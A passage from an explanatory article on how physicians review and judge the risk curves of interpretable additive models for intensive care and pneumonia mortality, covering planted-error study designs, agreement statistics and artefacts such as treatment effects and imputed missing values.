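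Planted dips can imitate real artefacts. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) describes two in another intensive care model. Someone had filled in missing values of a lung function measure with the average, 332. Healthier patients often go without this test, so the model learned a low risk at exactly that value. The curve for systolic blood pressure also has oddities at 175, 200 and 225, probably because clinicians intervene at those pressures.

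Researchers who flip a curve to plant an error have to make the change in the model's table of values, so that the plot still shows what the model does. The original curve should be one that independent physicians accept, because flipping a faulty curve might repair it. These physicians should write down their expectations first, label the curves separately and take no part in writing the questions. Curves they disagree about can go into a separate group. Researchers should also test the altered model on new patients. If it predicts no worse than the original, they can't be confident that they planted an error.

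Whoever plants the errors should have no contact with the physicians during the review. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026) provides a precedent from statistics. One team generated data from curves it knew, and separate teams had to estimate each curve at 200 points without knowing its true shape.

### Earlier studies with planted errors

The closest study used additive models, but its participants were data scientists rather than physicians. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) altered US census data on income. They replaced the true age with 38, the average, for 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000. This produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Eleven data scientists then explored the data and a model, six with an additive model's curves and five with SHAP explanations of a different model.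 Although a question directed them to the relationship between age and income, and any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing the problem, only four did. One of the others, who was using the additive model, said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Everyone in that study saw the altered data, so it can't show how often people would have been suspicious of a sound curve. Kaur and colleagues' survey of 197 data scientists did include a comparison. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but they were no more likely to voice a suspicion about it, and they rated it just as ready for use. Rearranging the names changed the charts but not the model, so with an additive model, this tests whether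 people notice a false explanation, which is a different skill from noticing a faulty model.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) repeated the age error with some datasets altered and others intact. The researchers recruited online workers, gave them 15 practice examples with feedback and tested them on 15 more. Workers who saw the additive model's explanations were right 64.4% of the time, compared with 40.7% for those who saw only predictions. A computer program trained on the same explanations was right every time, so the explanations contained enough information to answer correctly. However, overall accuracy doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms, and these workers had no expert knowledge of income.

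Studies with clinicians have mostly measured how planted errors affect their decisions. Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with the help of AI models, some of them deliberately biased. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), accuracy rose by 4.4 points with a standard model and its explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with biased predictions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that accuracy among the 457 clinicians still fell by 9.1 points when explanations accompanied the biased predictions. These explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

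He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, gave eight clinicians faulty explanations for ten recommended insulin doses. The researchers shuffled which patient features went with which effects, and experts checked that no result described a rare but plausible case. Risk curves chosen to contradict medical knowledge need the same check. The clinicians did not know about the faults, and much of the benefit they had gained from sound explanations disappeared or reversed, especially among junior doctors. Because they were not asked to look for errors, the result can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

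Warning reviewers about a fault can also affect whether they detect it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), people who had not been warned about a planted misleading signal did not clearly reject the faulty models with any of the explanation methods tested. People who had been warned clearly rejected them with only one of the methods. Physicians inspecting a real model get no such warning, so a realistic study shouldn't tell them which faults to look for.

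How well reviewers perform also depends on which errors are planted. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), people rejected models with other planted bugs more firmly than one that had learned to recognise animals by their backgrounds. A study that plants only glaring errors will therefore overstate how well reviewers detect errors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* notes that its test of unsafe AI advice used deliberately extreme cases and so gives only a lower bound on how often physicians follow dangerous recommendations. Planted errors should come in several sizes, including some close to the smallest departure that matters clinically.

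None of these studies had physicians look for planted errors in a medical model's risk curves. Liu and Yang's experiment with planted flaws in stroke models comes close, but the reviewer was a language model that could not see the curves.

### What such a study would measure

Suppose twelve physicians review 24 curves that independent labellers have accepted. The researchers make a faulty copy of each: eight with a dip of 0.25 log-odds, eight with a dip of 0.5, and eight flipped. Half of the physicians see faulty copies of twelve curves, four with each kind of error, and intact versions of the other twelve. The other half see the reverse. Every physician then judges twelve faulty and twelve intact curves in random order, and never sees two versions of the same one. Here are some invented results:

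| Version | Judgements | Flagged as faulty | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dip of 0.25 | 48 | 22 | 46% |
| Dip of 0.5 | 48 | 34 | 71% |
| Flipped | 48 | 45 | 94% |
| All faulty curves | 144 | 101 | 70% |
| Intact curves | 144 | 36 | 25% |

The detection rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 25%. The 70% depends on the mix of error sizes, so the detection rates for each size are more informative. Physicians catch nearly every flipped curve, but they flag curves with small dips only 21 percentage points more often than curves with nothing wrong. Some of those flags are probably lucky guesses. Asking physicians to mark the part of the curve they object to would show how many.

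Both rates are needed because physicians differ in how readily they object. A strict physician might flag 90% of the faulty curves and 50% of the intact ones, while a lenient one flags 50% and 10%. A standard measure from signal detection theory separates this strictness from the ability to tell the curves apart:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into the matching point on a standard normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. Both physicians have a d′ of 1.28, so they are equally good at telling faulty curves from intact ones, even though they would disagree about many individual curves. For the whole invented group, d′ is 1.2. A physician who flags faulty and intact curves equally often has a d′ of 0.

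A larger study would benefit more from extra curves than from extra physicians. Six physicians judge each small dip, so with the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, the 48 judgements are equivalent to 24 independent ones. Recruiting 60 physicians instead of 12 would raise this equivalent number only to about 35, while doubling the number of curves and keeping the original 12 physicians would raise it to 48. At the Münster team's pace of about three minutes per plot, each physician would then need just under two and a half hours.

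## What physicians did when asked to judge real curves

Physicians rarely help test readable models. Hegselmann and colleagues cite a review of 42 studies that applied explainable AI to electronic health records. Nine of the studies used models that people can read directly, and only three reported that human experts had confirmed the results. A newer paper, *Explainability in action*, compares the most important inputs of several models, including an EBM, with risk factors from the medical literature. No clinician reviewed the comparison, and the paper calls its findings "descriptive face-validity evidence only". Physicians did take part in the two Münster studies. In 2020, twelve of them each judged eight plots alone, and in 2022 a team of three went through an entire model together.

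### Reading a curve

The twelve physicians in the 2020 study worked in anaesthesia and intensive care. Four had a scientific background, four were specialists and four were residents, who are still training. Each watched a ten-minute video about machine learning and risk curves, then filled in a paper questionnaire while exploring the plots on a computer. They could point at any part of a curve to see its value.

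For each plot, the physicians read off the risk at a given value and then found a value that gave a stated risk. They got 91% of these 192 answers right. Most mistakes were slips, such as rounding wrongly or reading the neighbouring bin. Hegselmann and colleagues consider this task a very weak indicator of interpretability. The physicians did worse on the yes-or-no statements, getting 83% right. Since guessing gives the right answer half the time on these, a person who knew about two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would score as well.

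After each plot, the physicians rated how certain they were that they had understood it, on a seven-step scale from "Very Uncertain" to "Very Certain".

| Group | Values read correctly | Statements judged correctly | Median certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific background | 89% | 82% | Certain |
| Specialists | 100% | 89% | Between Certain and Slightly Uncertain |
| Residents | 84% | 78% | Slightly Uncertain |
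| All twelve | 91% | 83% | Certain |

The specialists were the most accurate, but the physicians with a scientific background were the most certain. Groups of four are too small to show that specialists in general read curves better. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to treat a physician's confidence as proof of understanding. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate their ability to read these plots.

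To the researchers' surprise, the physicians did about equally well on plots that matched medical knowledge and plots that contradicted it. With only four plots of each kind, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but it found no sign that physicians misread a curve because they disagree with it. In written comments on what made a plot hard to interpret, however, physicians mentioned conflict with medical knowledge six times, so a physician who says they can't interpret a plot may mean that they don't believe it.

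### Judging the size of an effect

Nearly all the statements concerned direction or rank, such as whether risk is above average at a certain pH. None required a physician to work out how much a curve changes a patient's chance of dying, which a physician needs to know to decide whether a departure from medical knowledge is large enough to matter.

The questionnaire probably mislabeled its risk scale, which would have made it difficult for physicians to judge the size of an effect. The label was "log10-odds", which means logarithms to base 10, but the paper converts the model's baseline of −2.48 into a risk of 7.71%, which is right only for natural logarithms. With base 10, the risk would be 0.33%. A physician who took the label literally would have thought that a rise of 0.3 doubles the odds of dying, when it multiplies them by 1.35. This would not have affected the scores, because the physicians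 only had to read numbers off the axis and compare them.

Even people who build models struggle with log-odds. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues tested 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan. Each participant saw the coefficients of a logistic regression with two inputs, along with one case and its predicted risk, and had to say how the risk would change if one input changed. Most answers about the direction were right. For the size, participants could choose 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or "don't know". "Don't know" was the most common answer, and wrong answers outnumbered right ones.

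The same people did much better with a version of each model in which an input adds a fixed amount of probability. Their success rate on the size question was 23 to 50 percentage points higher. Dervovic and colleagues did not tell participants which kind of model they were looking at, so people who know that a scale is in log-odds might do better than the participants did. But physicians usually have less practice with log-odds than AI researchers do. A simple remedy is to print the effect for a typical patient next to the curve. In the 2020 model, a rise of 0.3 in log-odds takes a patient at the baseline from a 7.7% risk of dying to 10.1%.

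### Why jagged curves are harder to read

The physicians' comments suggest that the shape of a plot mattered more to them than whether it agreed with medical knowledge. In five comments, they praised straight-line relationships as easy to interpret. In seven, they complained about risks that fluctuate with small changes in a measurement, and in another seven, about surfaces with a weak signal and no sharp borders. In five, they mentioned odd risks at very high or very low values.

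Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, measured how much the shape matters. They asked 57 people recruited online, not physicians, to rate the mental effort that curves demanded, from 1 (very, very low) to 9 (very, very high). The 144 curves came from additive models of real data, but the researchers removed the labels so that only the shape could affect the rating. They then looked for a property of the curves that predicted the average ratings. The best was the number of kinks, meaning points where a curve stops rising and starts falling, or the reverse:

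effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

This formula accounts for 86.4% of the variation in average effort between plots. It predicts an effort of 3.9 for a curve with four kinks and 7.1 for one with 50. Because of the logarithm, the first few kinks matter most. Going from one kink to two adds 0.56 to the predicted effort, while going from eleven to twelve adds only 0.11. Smoothing a few kinks out of a very jagged curve will therefore hardly make it easier to read.

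The formula is less good at predicting what one person will find hard. When participants had to say which of two plots took more effort, its prediction matched their choice 75% of the time. Effort is also different from error, although in a preliminary analysis Kruschel and colleagues found that more people misread values on the plots that the formula rated as more complex. All 57 participants got full marks on a short test of reading line graphs, which another 26 people failed, so the study can't show how weaker readers would do. Participants also didn't have to judge whether a shape made sense, as a physician reading a labelled creatinine curve does. The physician's task might be easier or harder depending on whether the curve is familiar.

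The obvious way to reduce kinks in an EBM's learned curves is to use fewer, wider bins. Hegselmann and colleagues recommended this after their 2020 study, which used the software's default of 256 bins. They used wider bins in 2022, but some curves still fluctuated. Even wider bins could hide real jumps in risk or put normal and abnormal values in the same bin.

### Deciding whether to keep a curve

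The 2020 questionnaire also included the question, "Would you include this risk function for in-hospital mortality prediction?" A hospital would have to make this decision about every curve before using a model. The physicians' answers agreed with each other no more than random answers would have.

Hegselmann and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the share of pairs of physicians who gave different verdicts on the same curve. Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, the share of pairs that would differ if one drew two verdicts at random from all the verdicts, regardless of curve. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance would predict (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016, *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*).

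Suppose three physicians judge four curves:

| Curve | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | Physician 3 | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | keep | keep | keep | 0 of 3 |
| B | keep | keep | remove | 2 of 3 |
| C | keep | remove | remove | 2 of 3 |
| D | remove | remove | remove | 0 of 3 |

Four of the 12 pairs differ, so Dₒ is 0.33. The six "keep" and six "remove" verdicts in the pile can form 66 pairs, 36 of them mixed, so Dₑ is 0.55. Alpha is 1 − 0.33/0.55, or about 0.39. The physicians agree in two thirds of the pairs, but they would agree in almost half by chance.

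For the twelve physicians in Münster, alpha was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10. It was 0.21 among those with a scientific background, −0.06 among the specialists and −0.12 among the residents. The intervals for these groups are wide and overlap, so they are not evidence that one group agreed more than another. The overall interval is also less certain than it looks, because the standard method resamples the judged items and there were only eight curves. Zapf and colleagues tested this method on simulated data with 50, 100 and 200 items and found that the intervals became more dependable as the number of items grew.

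### What an alpha near zero leaves open

Hegselmann and colleagues had predicted low agreement because the question left so much room for interpretation. They think some physicians were inclined to keep many curves and treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only curves that reflected their medical knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested because the paper doesn't report how many physicians kept each curve.

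Alpha takes nearly the same value for very different patterns of votes. In these invented examples, twelve physicians vote on eight curves, four of which match medical knowledge:

| Pattern | "Keep" votes | Pairs that agree | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 physicians keep each curve | 92% | 83% | −0.08 |
| 6 physicians keep each curve | 50% | 45% | −0.08 |
| 8 keep each matching curve, 4 keep each contradicting curve | 50% | 52% | 0.04 |
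| 10 keep everything, 2 keep only matching curves | 92% | 85% | 0.02 |
| 6 keep everything, 6 keep only matching curves | 75% | 73% | 0.28 |

In the top row, physicians nearly always agree with one another, but alpha is slightly negative because almost every vote is "keep" and chance would produce just as much agreement. Zapf and colleagues caution that such measures depend strongly on how common each verdict is. If the Münster physicians kept nearly everything, a low alpha would reflect their leniency rather than disagreement among them.

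The third row shows that an alpha near zero doesn't prove that physicians can't detect contradictions. As a group, these invented physicians keep matching curves twice as often as contradicting ones. But a hospital that asked only one of them would still often get the wrong verdict.

The last two rows apply the researchers' explanation by assuming that all twelve physicians agreed on which curves contradict medical knowledge and differed only in how strict they were. If half of them were strict, alpha would be 0.28, well above the published interval. Alpha falls inside the interval only if at least nine of the twelve were lenient. If fewer than nine were lenient, the physicians must also have disagreed about the medicine or voted on other grounds, such as how readable a plot was. The number of "keep" votes for each curve, which could be published in one line, would help to separate these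 possibilities.

Future studies could also ask physicians separately whether a curve departs from what they expected, where it does so, and whether the departure is large enough to justify removing the curve. If physicians agree on the departure but not on removal, a hospital can solve the problem by setting a common rule for removal, but such a rule won't help if they disagree on the departure itself.

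### A team inspects a whole model

In 2022, Hegselmann and colleagues had a team jointly judge the curves of their EBM, which predicts whether a patient who leaves intensive care will return or die within three days. They trained and tested the model on 15,589 stays at the Münster hospital, 5.7% of which had that outcome. The model had 80 curves and five surfaces. The team consisted of a senior physician from the intensive care units, a senior physician responsible for the department's data systems, and the model's developer.

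They discussed what each plot showed and checked it for four possible problems. The curve or surface might reproduce an inequality in health care, contain an artefact of how the hospital produced its data, contradict medical knowledge or be impossible to interpret. They then decided whether any problem justified removing it. Unlike the physicians in 2020, they could see confidence intervals and histograms of how many patients had each value.

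The physicians found no problem with 52 of the plots and at least one problem with each of the other 33. They removed 18 of those 33 and kept 15.

| Problem | Plots with the problem | Removed for it | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact of the data | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Not interpretable | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| Inequality in health care | 0 | 0 | – |

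Some plots had more than one problem, so the removals add up to more than 18. The team was least likely to remove plots that contradicted medical knowledge, and more than half of those stayed in the model. The team found no inequalities, but this is only weak reassurance because the model had no curve for the patient's sex, and inequalities can be hard to spot in a curve for something like blood chloride.

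The clearest success was with partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. One of the model's five curves for it showed a lower risk of returning for patients whose longest clotting time in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. After looking at the histograms, the team discovered that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. The dip in risk came from the way staff had previously measured clotting in heart surgery patients, so it would not apply to future patients. The team removed all five curves. Finding the cause took knowledge of how this hospital measured clotting, which a textbook would not have provided.

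The paper is inconsistent about what happened to the hematocrit curve, its main example of a contradiction with medical knowledge. An illustration shows the curve as removed, but the list of all 85 plots marks 18 as removed, and no hematocrit curve is among them. The illustration also shows a curve for fluctuations in carbon dioxide as removed because nobody could interpret it, but the list does not mark that curve as removed either.

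The team also kept some oddities. The curve for age, one of the most important in the model, has a peak at 60 that nobody could explain.

### What the team found difficult

The team had trouble deciding what to remove because most of the plots had at least one of the four problems to some degree. The three people made each decision together, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed if they had judged alone. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that a clear description of how a hospital will use the model would make it easier to write specific rules for removal.

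Clinicians normally consider many measurements together, along with the patient's history. To judge a risk curve, they have to consider one measurement at one moment, across patients who may have had very different treatment. Some of the inputs were also unfamiliar. Even when the physicians knew a blood value well, they had little feel for what a certain spread or trend in it meant. They could see what a surface's heat map showed but not what it implied for patients, often because the two measurements have no obvious connection in practice.

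The team members noticed that they tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence, which makes it harder for any curve to fail their review. They could partly check one of these explanations. They suspected that the curve for creatine kinase, an enzyme that damaged muscles release, really reflected how serious a patient's operation had been. But the curve kept its shape when the model had surgery as a separate input, and the team concluded that the relationship was probably more complicated.

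The team tended to trust the model where they understood less. They couldn't interpret 12 of the 80 curves, but kept seven of those. This defeats the purpose of the inspection, because keeping a curve they can't interpret means trusting the algorithm, just as they would with a model that nobody can read. A stricter team could require a positive reason to keep each curve, but would lose some that predict well.

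### Whether the inspection improved the model

Hegselmann and colleagues report that the inspection improved the model's performance on patients held back from training, which they say "suggests better generalization". Their main measure was PR-AUC, which is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, averaged over stricter and looser settings for flagging. Random guessing would score about the same as the share of all patients with the outcome, here around 0.06.

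| Version of the model | PR-AUC | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 80 curves and 5 surfaces, before inspection | 0.113 ± 0.018 | 0.646 ± 0.010 |
| 80 curves, no surfaces | 0.130 ± 0.021 | 0.681 ± 0.026 |
| 67 curves, after inspection | 0.119 ± 0.020 | 0.680 ± 0.025 |

The final model scores higher than the version the team inspected, but the whole gain comes from dropping the five surfaces. The developers had trained the version with 80 curves before they added any surfaces, and it scored better than the one with surfaces. They could have rejected the surfaces by comparing the two scores, without consulting a physician. They had chosen the surfaces for their performance on one year's patients, and the benefit did not carry over to the next year's.

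Physicians' judgements of individual curves reduced the total from 80 to 67. With those 13 curves removed, PR-AUC fell by 0.011 and ROC-AUC by 0.001. The paper says in one place that ROC-AUC rose, but its own figures show a fall. Both changes are small compared with the variation between the five data splits used to estimate uncertainty, so removing the curves made no clear difference to performance.

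Somewhat surprisingly, the score did not rise. The held-back patients were from 2019, when the clotting measurements changed, so the five clotting curves should have been misleading for these patients. Those curves accounted for about 6% of the model's total importance. Removing them may have helped a little while removing the other eight curves did harm, but the study didn't test the two groups separately. It also had no control. Developers could remove 13 other curves of similar importance and see whether the score falls further than it did with the physicians' choices.

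The removals can still be justified. A curve based on an outdated measurement should go even if the score stays the same, and a hospital might accept slightly worse predictions to get a model its staff can defend. Making the model small enough to inspect may have hurt its predictions more than the inspection itself did. With all 1,423 curves, PR-AUC was 0.151, although ROC-AUC was only 0.652.

The researchers also retrained the EBM on patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database used in 2020, where it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.760. Retraining produced new curves, so the result supports the choice of inputs but can't show whether the curves that the Münster team approved would hold for patients at another hospital.

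## Why a sound model and a sound physician can disagree

When a curve contradicts a physician, both can be right. The curve describes patients who received whatever treatment their hospital gave them, while the physician may be thinking about the disease itself. In other cases, the curve accurately reproduces a quirk in how staff recorded the data. The best-known disagreement between a sound model and physicians arose in a 1990s pneumonia project, and it was one reason the most accurate models were not used on patients.

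### The asthma rule

The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer for them. According to Caruana and colleagues, neural networks predicted best, with a ROC-AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the networks led by about 0.02.

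Another method produced if-then rules, which were less accurate but readable. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Physicians know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, yet the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had kept their risk low.

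The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially aggressive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single number that anyone could see and change.

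Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to the 14,199 patients, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, and recommend investigating this before anyone removes or edits the curves.

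These effects are not large. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports that asthma lowered the odds of dying by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and a history of chest pain by more than 30%. The asthma effect is a change of −0.22 in log-odds, so a team that looked only for departures of at least 0.25 from a flat line would have missed it. If the team had first written down that asthma should raise the risk, it would have noticed that the curve runs opposite to that expectation.

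### Two correct answers

An invented example shows how the model and the physician can both be right. Suppose 20% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia die without treatment and 5% die with intensive care, while 11% of other pneumonia patients die.

| Patients | Deaths | Log-odds | Difference from other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others | 11% | −2.09 | – |
| Asthmatic, treated | 5% | −2.94 | −0.85 |
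| Asthmatic, untreated | 20% | −1.39 | +0.70 |

If the hospital gives intensive care to every asthmatic patient, its records contain only the 5% death rate, and a model fitted to them learns a difference of about −0.85. A physician who is asked how dangerous asthma is for someone with pneumonia thinks of the untreated disease and expects about +0.70. Both values are correct, but the model's includes the effect of the hospital's usual care and the physician's does not.

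The direction of the curve depends on how many asthmatic patients the hospital treats. If it gives intensive care to a share t of them, chosen without regard to how ill they are, their recorded death rate is

0.05t + 0.20(1 − t)

At t = 0.6 this equals 11%, and the curve is flat. The curve rises, as the physician expects, in a hospital that treats fewer than 60% of asthmatic patients, and falls in one that treats more, even though asthma is equally dangerous in both.

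Accuracy scores won't reveal the problem, because the held-back patients received the same treatment.

An admission decision depends on each patient's risk of death at home and in hospital. For the asthmatic patients in this example, these risks are 20% and 5%, so admission saves 15 lives per 100 patients. Suppose the other patients die at a rate of 11% wherever they are treated. A hospital that sends home the patients with the lowest predicted risk will start with the asthmatic ones. For every 1,000 asthmatic patients it sends home, the model predicts 50 deaths, but 200 will die.

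The physician's answer is therefore closer to what the decision requires, but it isn't sufficient either, because a patient can be at high risk and gain nothing from admission. The decision depends on how much admission would change the patient's risk, which is a causal effect of admission rather than of asthma. A risk curve shows only a conditional association, here the difference in risk between matched patients with and without asthma who received the usual care. That is the right quantity for some purposes, such as forecasting how many patients will die next winter if the hospital keeps treating people as it does now.

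Adding intensive care as a model input would not solve the problem. If every asthmatic patient received it, the records contain no asthmatics who went without it for the model to learn from. Randomly withholding care would provide those cases, but Caruana and colleagues point out that this is usually unethical. Lengerich and colleagues also describe what appear to be the same pneumonia records as covering only people who were already inpatients, at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. No model can learn directly from such records what happens to patients who stay at home.

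### Who gets into the records

Treatment may not fully explain the asthma curve, because the records cover only inpatients. If physicians admit asthmatic patients for milder pneumonia than they would other patients, the asthmatic patients in the data were less ill to begin with. Their death rate would then be low even if intensive care made no difference.

In *Neural Additive Models* (2020), for example, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues used MIMIC-II, an early version of the Boston intensive care database, to fit an additive model whose curves are small neural networks. In the model, having AIDS lowered the predicted risk of death. Doctors told them that this was probably correct, because AIDS is one of the more treatable reasons for being in intensive care. A patient admitted for AIDS is less likely to be there for something worse.

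A physician who compares people with AIDS to healthy people will expect AIDS to raise risk. The model compares them with other intensive care patients, all of whom are seriously ill, so it can find that AIDS lowers risk. A yes-or-no input such as asthma or AIDS has only two points on its curve, so the shape can't show whether treatment or the selection of patients reversed the expected direction. To distinguish these causes, a team needs to know how ill the patients were when they arrived and what care they then received.

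### Missing values that look like measurements

The heart rate curve in the pneumonia model is odd for a different reason. Risk is high below 30 beats a minute and above 125, as physicians would expect, but it is also raised at every normal rate in between. Caruana and colleagues noticed that 91% of the patients had a recorded heart rate of 0. Staff had either not measured the pulse or not written it down because it was normal.

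*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset in which no patient had a recorded heart rate between 38 and 125. The paper's EBM adds 0.22 to the log-odds in this empty range, because the nearest recorded rates on either side were dangerous ones. It subtracts 0.04 at zero, the value given to healthy patients whose heart rate was not recorded.

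A physician would be right to object to the 0.22. It doesn't lower the model's accuracy on the records because it affects no patient in them, and earlier users of the data had not noticed the gap. The harm would begin when a hospital started entering real heart rates. With the pneumonia model's baseline of −2.197, a patient with a healthy pulse of 80 would get a predicted risk of 12.2% instead of 9.6%.

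This kind of coding leaves a cluster of patients at one impossible value, usually with a low risk, and often a gap where the normal values should be. The curve for blood urea nitrogen has such a cluster at zero. A histogram of patients under the curve makes both the cluster and the gap easy to see.

The height of the curve at the code for "missing" can also indicate why values are missing. If they were missing by chance, the unmeasured patients would be an average group, and their point on a centred curve would be close to zero. A point well below zero suggests that staff skipped the test for patients who looked well. Chen and colleagues turned this into a significance test. In simulated data where missingness depended on the patients' other measurements, it detected that dependence about 90% of the time.

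Filling in missing values with the average causes a different problem. The earlier example of a dip in risk at the average lung function came from the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs transfer oxygen to the blood. Clinicians often pinch a fingertip instead, and if the colour returns quickly, they don't order the test. In Chen and colleagues' version of the data, 60% of patients had no measured P/F ratio, and their records contained the average of the others, 323.6. Healthy lungs have a ratio of around 1,000. The value 323.6 therefore covers a large group of patients who are breathing well and a small group with damaged lungs, and the model gives both groups the same low risk. Redrawing the curve can't correct this, because the model can't tell the two groups apart.

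Agarwal and colleagues give two signs that filled-in averages have caused a dip. It sits exactly at the average, and its risk is close to that of healthy patients. Chen and colleagues automated the search by measuring how sharply each bin departs from its neighbours. For bins of equal width, their measure is proportional to

fₖ₋₁ − 2fₖ + fₖ₊₁

where fₖ is the curve's value in bin k. On a steady slope with values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, this comes to 0. On a dip with values of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.4, it comes to 1.4. Their program flags the most extreme 5% or so of bins and reports any that contain the average. It reported 4 of 13 continuous inputs in the intensive care data, including a heart rate spike that they had overlooked by eye.

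More sophisticated methods estimate each missing value from the patient's other measurements. When Chen and colleagues tried two of them on the P/F ratio, both gave the unmeasured patients values well below 1,000. This scattered healthy patients across the range from 0 to 800 and lowered the predicted risk of the ill patients in that range. The resulting curve has no sharp dip at one value, so physicians would have less reason to object to it, even though its predictions are wrong for more patients.

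### Inputs that share an effect

The Glasgow Coma Scale total is the sum of grades for eye opening, speech and movement. Hegselmann and colleagues found with their 2020 model that separate curves for the total and its parts make sense only when read together.

Suppose a total score is the sum of three parts, and each point lost from the total raises the log-odds of dying by 0.1. One model could have a slope of −0.1 for the total and flat curves for the three parts. Another could have a slope of −0.3 for the total and +0.2 for each part. Any physician would reject the second model's curve for movement, because better movement appears to raise the risk. But a patient who loses a point for movement also loses a point from the total, so the log-odds rise by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, as in the first model. The two models therefore make identical predictions for every patient.

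Most related measurements are not tied together this exactly. Creatinine and blood urea nitrogen both rise when the kidneys fail, for example, but one can be high without the other. One division of the effect between them then fits the data better than another, though sometimes by so little that chance determines which one the model learns.

Nori and colleagues designed the EBM to train on one input at a time in rotation, partly to keep one of several related inputs from taking all of their shared effect. Related inputs tend to split the effect instead, so each curve may look flatter than a physician would expect from that measurement alone.

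Retraining the model can show that two related curves share an effect. If one gets steeper whenever the other gets flatter, and their sum barely changes, the team should judge the sum. In the coma scale example, the team would ask the physician how risk should change when a patient loses a point for movement, and compare the answer with the combined change of 0.1.

### Too few patients

The dip after age 100 in the pneumonia model's age curve may just be overfitting, since the error bars from age 90 to 106 are wide enough to be consistent with a constant risk. But Caruana and colleagues mention that people who live this long may be unusually robust for genetic reasons. A physician could find either explanation convincing, and the data can't show which is right.

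They are similarly unsure about the jump at 86, and suggest training on another sample to see whether it persists. Clinicians may treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realising it, or the jump may be a product of the model, since the error bars widen there. Departures caused by sparse data tend to appear at the ends of a curve, where the histogram is nearly empty, and to change or disappear on retraining.

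### Treatment that starts at a round number

Treatment can reverse a yes-or-no input like asthma, and it can also bend a curve partway along. Clinicians often begin a treatment when a measurement passes a convenient number. Risk may then climb up to that number and drop beyond it, as in this invented example:

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Risk untreated | Risk treated | Recorded risk if treatment starts at 5 | Recorded risk if treatment starts at 3 |
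|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 16% | 12% | 16% | 12% |
| 5 | 20% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 6 | 24% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The treatment is itself risky, so it harms patients with a creatinine of 2 but helps those above 3. If the hospital waits until 5 to treat, recorded risk peaks at 4 and then falls, even though the disease keeps getting worse. If it starts treating at 3, the curve rises and then levels off. The fall from 16% to 12% may therefore mean that patients just below the threshold would benefit from earlier treatment. If clinicians follow the threshold only loosely, the curve has a rounded hump instead of a sharp drop.

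Lengerich and colleagues trained EBMs on each of four datasets and looked for two such patterns, discontinuous risk and paradoxical risk. The datasets were the pneumonia data and three versions of the Boston intensive care database, MIMIC-II (24,509 hospital stays), MIMIC-III (27,349) and MIMIC-IV (76,540). The three MIMIC versions together span about three decades at one hospital.

Risk is discontinuous where it jumps at a particular value. To test a jump, they replace it with a straight line between the neighbouring steps of the curve and calculate how much less probable the recorded outcomes become:

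T = log-likelihood with the jump − log-likelihood with the line

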